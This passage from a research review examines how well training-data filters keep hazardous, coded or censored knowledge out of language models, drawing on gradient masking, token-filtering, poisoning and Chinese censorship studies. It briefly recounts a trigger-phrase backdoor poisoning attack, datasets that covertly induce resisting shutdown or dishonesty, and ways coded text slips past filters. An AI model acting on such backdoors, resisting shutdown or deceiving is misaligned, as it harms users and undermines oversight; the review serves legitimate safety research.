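3. When a text is confidently labelled as safe, switch off the reserved weights while the model reads it, so that the rest of the model learns to do without them.
4. When a text has neither label, train all the weights as usual.
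5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Spanish text that the filter missed has no label, so training on it can adjust any weight in the model. In practice, it mostly adjusted the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues ran unlabelled Spanish stories through a trained model and found that the gradients were largest, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part. They attribute this to absorption, in which the reserved weights specialise in Spanish early on and any new Spanish text then tends to use and adjust them.

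To find out how much still escaped into the rest of the model, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from which they could read off how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. In one run of the new method, a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

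leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

For an ordinary filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. With the new method, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters, so the method may work better as models grow.

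The Wikipedia experiment gives a better idea of the side effects of filtering. For each subject, the table shows how much of the unfiltered model's training computation would have been enough to match the filtered model. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
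| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because the saved computation went to training on more text about other subjects. Selective Gradient Masking instead had a computational overhead of about 5%, which is a lot of money in a frontier training run. It also damaged knowledge of medicine and chemistry much more than the weak filter did. Its effect was not much harder to undo than that of filtering. Fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology restored the lost knowledge, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one.

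All these models were tiny. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor with 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the training data was unlabelled, ordinary filtering produced a model that predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With the paper's method, the model did only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60%.

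That result looks much weaker than a leakage of 0.7%, but the two measures aren't comparable. A model gets better at predicting virology papers partly by getting better at English, and no filter prevents that. In an easier test on children's stories with complete labels, a topic that the filter had removed entirely still scored 65%. Roland and colleagues labelled all the data for their larger models, which had up to 5 billion parameters, so those experiments don't test what a model learns from missed text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a related method used on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only in later stages of training.

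### Random mistakes and systematic ones

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford damaged their own filter to see how much mistakes matter. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They then flipped a share r of its decisions at random, in both directions, which made the error rate

1 − [0.89 × (1 − r) + 0.11 × r]

The experiment used models of up to 521 million parameters, trained at different levels of noise, which was added by flipping some of the filter's decisions. Flipping 5% of them, for example, raises the filter's error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first few added errors caused most of the loss in the filter's effectiveness, and further errors had less and less effect.

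Rathi and Radford found that lowering the threshold helped but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. They tested this on their best classifier, not the damaged ones, so the result is only indirect evidence that a bad classifier can make a good filter. A lower threshold would still miss text like the poker invitation.

In all the tests with deliberate errors, the text the filter missed was chosen at random, so Spanish stories without a label were like those with one. Coded text gets through because it differs from the text the classifier learned to recognise, so these tests could overstate or understate what a model learns from it.

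Random labelling errors probably make Selective Gradient Masking look too good. Absorption works because the missed stories contain many of the same Spanish words as the labelled ones. Roland and colleagues say the effect applies to "similar" unlabelled examples, and they aren't yet sure that absorption is the right explanation. A coded post about "fish" and "chips" has little in common with labelled text about gambling. Training on it might well adjust the same weights as training on a restaurant review, and those weights stay in the model after the reserved ones are removed.

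The bias is harder to predict for an ordinary filter. Every missed Spanish story in the experiments was in good Spanish, but a coded post may teach the model little about its real subject, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger. On the other hand, the coded posts may all be about the same few things, which could increase the danger.

One of Rathi and Radford's experiments comes closer to testing systematic error. They used a weak classifier, built on a model of 13 million parameters, to label the training examples for a stronger one. A weak classifier tends to get the same kinds of passage wrong every time. The stronger classifier still outperformed the weak one at judging individual tokens, but did worse than it at judging whole documents. The token result is encouraging for token filtering, but the stronger model could correct mistakes about medicine because it had been trained on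 a lot of plainly written medical text. It would have had no comparable training on a private code.

### How often a model has to read a fact

Models seldom remember a fact they have read once. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model, through its training and found that it was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the corpus. Recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may not learn a fact at any clear moment, and proposes measuring how recall changes with the number of times the model has encountered the fact.

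What a model learns from the documents a filter misses depends on how they are distributed across facts. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 hazardous documents covering 100 facts, with 100 documents on each, and the filter misses 200. If it misses them at random, the model trains on about two documents per fact and probably learns very little. If members of a forum discuss two of the facts only in code and the filter misses all of their posts, the model trains on 100 documents about each of those two facts. The filter's recall is 98% in both cases, but the second model has a much better chance of learning a hazardous fact, and an experiment with random errors can't detect this difference.

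Larger models may also need fewer mentions of a fact to learn it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how often two things, such as a country and its currency, had to appear together before a model stored the relation in a simple, regular form. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint appearances than one with 1 billion. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the general finding that larger models learn more from each example.

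Sceptics of filtering cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly and colleagues tried to make models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document they planted in the training data contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

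Souly and colleagues designed all 250 of those documents to teach the same pattern, though. A forum's posts cover many different things, and a model would need repeated examples of each. The experiment does show that a model can learn a very rare pattern if it is consistent enough. A few hundred posts in which "the Geordie cough" is always followed by advice about "the sleepy jab" might therefore teach a model to connect the two phrases, but it could do so without learning what either of them means.

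### A code with no plain counterpart

Researchers on multilingual models have directly tested whether facts learned in one vocabulary are available in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English. Both copies had the same grammar and were split into tokens the same way, but each had its own set of tokens, so the model had no direct way to tell that a word in one copy was the same as a word in the other.

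They added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy, reworded every time. They then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in copy A to the number of times it had read the fact in each copy:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much reading a fact in copy B helps the model answer questions in A, relative to reading it in copy A. At 100% the two help equally, and at 0% reading the fact in B doesn't help. Gaber and colleagues averaged the ratio over both directions.

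| What the two copies shared | Value of reading a fact in the other copy |
|---|---|
| No tokens, 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| No tokens, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| The same tokens, but with different meanings | −2.6% |
| A fifth of each token's internal representation | 8.6% |
| Half of each token's internal representation | 82.7% |

The slightly negative figures are noise around zero. The third row is the closest to coded language because the model saw familiar tokens that stood for something else. None of the facts carried over in that case. Results for real languages were only a little higher, at 0.9% for English and Arabic in the smaller model and 5.9% in the larger one.

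In most coded posts, only one or two words in a sentence are in code. In "Three of the ladies have the Geordie cough", the model can learn a lot from "three", "have" and "cough", and from the rest of the thread. If the posts were entirely in cipher, missing them would matter much less, because the model could read a whole forum and still be unable to answer a plainly worded question about it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran an experiment closer to this situation. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about real people and things, but replaced the names with meaningless aliases. Even without definitions of the aliases, the models lost less accuracy on new questions than one might expect. They evidently learned a good deal about what each alias stood for from the plain words around it.

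A code word that appears in otherwise plain sentences probably works like such an alias. The model learns that the Geordie cough affects hens, twists their necks and calls for the sleepy jab, without connecting any of this to Newcastle disease. A forum member who asks about the Geordie cough may therefore get a useful answer, but the coded text doesn't help an outsider who asks about Newcastle disease. The filter would appear to have worked in a safety test that uses standard scientific names.

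Some uses don't require even that much understanding. Stranisci and colleagues point out that models trained on drug adverts tend to repeat brand names and purchase phrases when someone asks about drugs. A buyer who already knows the slang could use a seller's name that the model had only memorised.

### Working out the plain meaning from hints

A capable model might also work out for itself what a code stands for. Rathi and Radford's example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from scraps in English web pages, is only partly comparable. In one scrap, a man concedes in English that others are cleverer than he is, then adds in French that he is no imbecile, so the English suggests roughly what the French means. People who write in code to avoid a moderator don't usually put a rough translation beside it. GPT-2 also learned a language, whose common words recur often, rather than a set of rare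 facts.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested the idea with the censoring of dangerous knowledge in mind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on statements giving the distance and direction of unnamed cities from known ones. One of the unnamed cities, "City 50337", was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement gave the answer. The fine-tuned models named the cities correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also often picked the right local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

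The models did worse when they were given up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of being trained on them, so they had probably worked out the locations during training. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. But the dataset contained 5,045 statements about each city and nothing else. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make similar inferences in cases that mattered for safety. Given how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, that may no longer be true.

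The models also already knew a great deal about Paris. They only had to match a new label to a familiar city to use everything they knew about it. If a filter had removed every plain mention of Paris, they could have learned only the city's location. Similarly, if the filter has removed Newcastle disease from a model's training data, the model can't work out that the Geordie cough is Newcastle disease, and it would know only what was on the forum. Coded text is therefore more dangerous when the filter for plain text is poor, because the model has more plain knowledge to connect the code to.

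A model may pick up a tendency from its training text without having to decode anything. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to build fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. They found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours that included recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. For one of their methods, they used a keyword filter and a language model judge to remove every answer that mentioned or hinted at the behaviour. Machine learning researchers who read samples of the data predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

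These datasets are rare and came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often harmless-looking text has such effects by accident. Ye and colleagues mention one accidental case, in which a set of business tasks made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. A filter for coded text would not help in such cases, because the text has no hidden meaning to find. Developers may be able to screen for the side effects in other ways, since a frontier model predicted them with 86% accuracy on the same datasets, much better than the researchers did.

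### The dictionary in the corpus

A model doesn't have to work out a code if its training data also explains it. People explain codes in slang dictionaries, news stories about what teenagers are saying, advice pages for parents and research papers on censorship. These explanations look harmless, and mostly are on their own. An entry that reads "Geordie cough: Newcastle disease virus" contains one term from the *Deep Ignorance* list, and that filter only passed documents on for closer review if they contained at least two. A better classifier would presumably keep the entry too, because it doesn't explain how to do anything.

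Models can use such explanations later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly reports that models use facts from training data to draw conclusions about examples they are given later.

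Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing how a gloss affects a model. They paired some of their aliases with definitions that identified the real person or thing, and the models learned to take in the definitions that were consistent with the questions and answers. Training favors this because a correct definition helps a model predict the rest of its training text. A slang dictionary that fits how people on a forum write might therefore influence a model more than one that doesn't.

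Even so, the model has to combine two facts. If someone asks in plain words how keepers treat Newcastle disease, it has to recall that the forum calls it the Geordie cough, and then what the forum says about the Geordie cough. Models often fail at this when they have to answer immediately. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia with written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of questions that required two facts from memory, although they knew each fact separately. When the facts were in the prompt, they got at least 94% right, even with three facts to combine.

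Models get better at combining facts only slowly as they train on more text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had only begun to combine two facts about people's birth years. They were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came before the question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research suggesting that the reason may be that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly in its earlier layers but doesn't use it in the later ones.

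This gives a developer less protection than it seems to. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and once a model has written "the forum calls this the Geordie cough", it needs only one more fact from memory. Users can also explain the slang themselves or have the model look it up on the web. Deleting slang dictionaries from the training data would therefore do little to stop a determined user, and it would make the model less useful to moderators and worried parents.

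A small experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could invent some facts, write posts about them in code, and train four small models: one on the coded posts, one on the glosses, one on both and one on neither. They would then question each model in plain words and in code, with written reasoning on and off. If the model trained on both did much better on plain questions than the one trained only on the posts, glosses would be a serious problem. If the two did equally well, the surrounding words would be revealing what the code meant, and a good classifier could probably use those words too.

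In the meantime, a developer is better off using the glosses than deleting them. One dictionary entry could help a model understand every post that uses the code, but it could also help the developer find and delete all of those posts before training. If the posts are gone, the model can learn from the entry only that some poultry keepers use another name for Newcastle disease.

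## What Chinese training data shows

Developers have trained many models on the Chinese web, which is full of spam for illegal services. Censors have also removed a lot of political text from it. Nobody designed this training as an experiment on filtering, so most of the results have more than one explanation. But they come from real text at full scale, unlike the experiments with Spanish children's stories and invented bicycle companies.

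### Gambling adverts in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, using a sample of text:

1. Start with single bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token and give it the next free number.
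4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

A long phrase gets its own token only if it is common in the sample, and more common phrases usually get lower numbers. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of the pornographic app 青青草 ("green grass") is number 56,167, and Donald Trump's Chinese name is number 161,031. Anyone can look up these numbers, because OpenAI publishes the vocabulary, though not the training data.

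Zhang and colleagues had 12 native speakers sort GPT-4o's Chinese tokens by hand before using a search-based detector to check other models' vocabularies. When a phrase looked innocent, the sorters searched for it on Google and counted it as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results were. They found 773 "polluted" tokens of three or more characters, including 459 connected with gambling and 219 with pornography. The rest were connected with unofficial game servers or video sites, or were odd phrases such as "leave something for the master".

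The share this represents depends on which tokens are in the total. The paper's abstract says that pornography and gambling make up more than 23% of tokens with more than two characters, but its detailed counts give different figures:

| Tokens counted | Total | All polluted tokens | Pornography and gambling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more characters | About 1,660 | 773 (46.6%) | 678 (40.9%) |
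| Two or more characters | 3,920 | 912 (23.3%) | 799 (20.4%) |

The abstract's 23% seems to be all polluted tokens as a share of tokens with two or more characters. Even the 46.6% is uncertain, because a screenshot of the sorting tool shows only 923 tokens with three or more characters.

Neither percentage measures how much of the training text was spam. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes a report that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, but wrongly concludes that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. As one reader replied, spammers repeat long phrases, so their phrases can fill the list of longest tokens even if most of the text isn't spam.

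Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the amount of spam from the token numbers. On four open corpora, they found that a token's frequency F falls with its number i roughly as

F(i) = a × i^b

where b is negative. They then applied this to mC4, the multilingual version of C4, where they could check the answer. The formula put polluted tokens at 3.13% of the Chinese text, and the true figure was 2.14%. This counts only the polluted words themselves, so the pages that contain them could make up a much larger share. One mC4 page is an ordinary news article with gambling terms at the top and bottom, one of which appears 67 times.

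For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that one Japanese porn actress's name made up 0.000085% of the training text and that pages connected with her made up about 0.5%. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the token for her name got nearly the same number as in GPT-4o's vocabulary. This supports the estimate for the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, but the model itself may have been trained on different text.

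Most of the polluted phrases are in plain language, such as "everyday lottery" and "watch online", because advertisers want strangers to understand them. "Green grass" is closer to coded language, but it is also a brand name that anyone can search for. A private code would rarely be common enough to get its own token, so the vocabulary shows that spam got into OpenAI's sample but gives little idea of how much truly coded text did.

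### Terms that GPT-4o could not repeat

Zhang and colleagues then asked several OpenAI models to explain the polluted tokens or simply repeat them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations.

| Model | Ordinary tokens explained | Polluted tokens explained | Ordinary tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
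| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary without these tokens, so it processes "green grass" as several smaller, familiar pieces. GPT-4o receives the whole phrase as one number. If that number seldom appeared in its training, GPT-4o has learned little about what it stands for and can't even copy the phrase.

One explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw web text, then cleaned the data before training the model. A Language Log reader similarly argued that the tokenizer's data can differ from the model's, and that tokens missing from the model's data would be undertrained. If so, GPT-4o's failures are evidence that filtering worked, because the model hardly learned phrases that were very common in the raw text.

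Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the pretraining data contained the spam but that the phrases hardly appeared in later stages of training. They point out that GPT-4o often responds to one polluted token with others, as if it had learned that they occur together. A model trained on thousands of gambling footers might learn only that one gambling term follows another.

The failure to repeat the phrases fits the first explanation better, since a model that had read a phrase very often could usually copy it. But untrained tokens may also be easy to confuse with one another, which could explain the answers full of other polluted tokens. Only OpenAI could settle this, by counting the tokens in the model's actual training data.

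Even if OpenAI did clean the data, its filter may not have deciphered any codes. Spam pages are repetitive, so a program that deletes near-copies or low-quality pages would remove many of them without linking "green grass" to pornography. Coded conversations between forum members lack this repetition, so deleting near-copies would not remove them.

The test also doesn't show whether a model knows the hidden meanings. DeepSeek-V3 was told to check whether the explanation matched the phrase's meaning, so it might have accepted a literal answer about a lawn. GPT-4-turbo's 72.2% could partly come from literal explanations. Its vocabulary also has few long Chinese tokens of any kind, so the absence of polluted ones doesn't prove that its training data was clean.

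### Censorship before the crawler arrives

China's censors remove text from the web before any AI developer can collect it, so censorship resembles a training-data filter applied to a whole country's writing. But the government also adds its own text, which makes the effects of deletion hard to isolate.

*The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) compares two Chinese encyclopedias. Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names, and their edits are reviewed before publication. Its pages on national leaders and political events must cite state media. Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, allows anonymous edits and has refused to follow the censorship rules.

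In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained separate word embeddings on Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. According to Brandknew's *A study finds that algorithms learn to associate words with other words*, "democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike ones. Programs built on the embeddings scored news headlines as positive or negative. The Wikipedia version gave higher scores to headlines with words such as "election" and "freedom", while the Baidu version favored headlines with "surveillance" and "social control".

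This is good evidence that a censored corpus can change a program's attitudes, but it doesn't show that the program lacked any particular fact. The two encyclopedias also have different writers and cite different sources, so Yang and Roberts could not tell how much of the difference came from deleted text.

Ahmed and Knockel next looked for censored text in Common Crawl. They searched for 326 websites known to follow China's censorship rules, including government and state media sites, and found pages from all of them except the Macao government's site. This shows that such text was available to developers, but not how much of it any model was trained on.

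They also asked chatbots the same questions in simplified characters, which are used mainly in mainland China, and in traditional ones. The answers in simplified characters tended to skip over human rights abuses that the answers in traditional characters described in detail. They asked only a few exploratory questions and did not score the answers. If the pattern is real, the models still contained the facts, and mainland censorship mostly affected which ones appeared in the answers. In a follow-up, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call such effects "censorship bias", a term that also covers the effects of self-censorship.

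### State media in the training data

The best evidence on what the Chinese government adds to training data comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app. They then searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for pages that shared long runs of words with these articles.

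Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who banned those sites to remove state media would miss about 88% of the copies. Searching for the shared wording would work much better, because newspapers reprint the scripts almost word for word. When people write in code and vary their wording, a filter has no shared wording to search for.

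Waight and colleagues tested whether the commercial models had been trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of the dataset.

The researchers also further pretrained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training data included relatively little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects, and a third on other Chinese web pages. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the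 original model answered that it is, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

A filter that caught 99% of the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX would still miss about 31,000, nearly five times the 6,400 articles used to train the model. As with the medical papers from PubMed, this comparison overstates the danger, because the model was trained on the articles all at once. The result also concerns a propensity rather than knowledge of a fact, such as where to buy a drug.

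Commercial models showed the same tendency. In one test, human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers shown unlabelled and in the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Chinese writing may be friendlier to China for reasons other than state control, but across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that models tended to describe a government more favourably in the national language than in English if the country had less press freedom.

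The effect of removing text looks much weaker. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested several models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, many about events and people that censors had suppressed. OpenAI's models gave completely inaccurate answers to only 6% to 10% of the questions in Chinese, though an answer could avoid that label by including the main points and still leave a lot out. But decades of censorship evidently had not kept these models from learning the basic facts, presumably because people outside China had written them down in plain words.

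### The five per cent rule

China also requires its own AI developers to control what they train on. According to Pan and Xu, rules that took effect in August 2023 make companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. During a campaign in 2025, the internet regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict web-crawling standards.

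TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into more specific requirements. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that an October 2023 draft told developers to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate. The draft listed 31 risks in five categories, covering both training data and models' answers. TC260 issued the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

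A 5% limit applies to each source as a whole, unlike a filter that judges each document separately. A site with 100,000 pages could have 5,000 illegal ones and stay within the limit, so a developer would need a second filter to remove them. But when a developer judges a site from a sample, nobody has to recognise every bad page.

Suppose reviewers recognise only 20% of coded pages, the same invented figure as in the earlier examples. If half of a forum's pages are coded adverts for illegal goods, the reviewers mark 10% of its pages as illegal and blacklist the forum. If a fifth of a larger site's pages are coded adverts, the reviewers mark only 4% of its pages and let the whole site through, including the adverts.

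Chinese models' vocabularies look much cleaner than GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 48 long tokens in Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 in DeepSeek-V3, some of them false alarms. Qwen's gambling tokens were mostly plain terms such as "slot machine". These cleaner vocabularies are only weak evidence about the rules, because a developer can choose a vocabulary separately from the training data. Qwen's team started with an existing vocabulary and added common Chinese words. DeepSeek built its own from 24 gigabytes of text, a small enough sample to clean carefully.

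### What Chinese models know but don't tell

If Chinese developers had completely filtered censored events out of their training data, their models would contain no information about those events. But a model that doesn't answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may still contain the answer. Later training may have taught it not to respond, or the company may have blocked the question before it reached the model.

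*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on claims critical of China, and the company's own system rejected 55 of the 200 prompts. Counting these as the model's refusals would give a false picture of what Moonshot had trained it to do. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its count of refusals includes some answers in which a model said it didn't know the politician, which may have been true.

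Counting only outright refusals also misses many evasive answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models avoided the question, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with only 2% in English.

Some wrong answers seem to result from missing knowledge. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, at least twice the rate of the OpenAI models. Pan and Xu acknowledge that gaps in the training data can produce such mistakes.

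They doubt that training data explains most of the difference between Chinese and foreign models, though. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions in Chinese and BaiChuan about 60%, while none of the foreign models refused more than 3%. If a lack of Chinese text on these subjects were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions.

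Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, went further and tried to extract the missing facts from the models. They wrote questions on 12 censored subjects, including Tiananmen and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and kept 90 for the main test. To build a list of correct facts, they collected answers from GPT-4.1-mini, had another model check them, and kept more than 1,500.

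They then used several methods to make the models less likely to hide information. In one, they showed the model 16 correctly answered questions on other subjects before asking a sensitive one. In another, they gave it the start of a document that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an unbiased one, and let it continue the text. They also fine-tuned models on examples of honest answers that had nothing to do with China.

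The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small Alibaba model, each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The fine-tuning raised the share of facts that met this standard from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have known most of them already or been able to infer them. The two methods that only changed the prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

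The models could often recognise their own false answers too. When researchers showed a censored model its own answer, presented as another model's work, and asked whether it was true, the model judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. This would be hard to explain if the model had never learned about the subject.

The 73% is not an estimate of how much censored history the model knows. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen often answered falsely, and favoured those it sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. This suited a study of concealment, but it skews the questions towards subjects the model knows. Some of the facts are also easy to guess, such as that people remember the Tiananmen victims with candles. The facts the model never stated may be ones it didn't know or ones it still concealed.

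The results don't show that a model learned any fact from coded posts about "May 35th". The main difficulty is that these models were also trained on foreign text. English newspapers and Chinese Wikipedia describe the Tiananmen massacre in plain words, so a model could have learned about it there even if a filter had caught every mention on mainland sites. A model's knowledge of the massacre also doesn't prove that a filter failed, because the developer might have removed little of this text and relied on later training to stop the model from discussing it.

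A better test would use local events described only on Chinese platforms. Researchers could sort the events by whether people mostly wrote about them plainly or in code, then question open-weight models using Casademunt's methods. If the models knew the first group but not the second, that would suggest that models learn little from coded posts. The researchers would need a record of the events to write the questions, and would have to make sure that the models hadn't read it.
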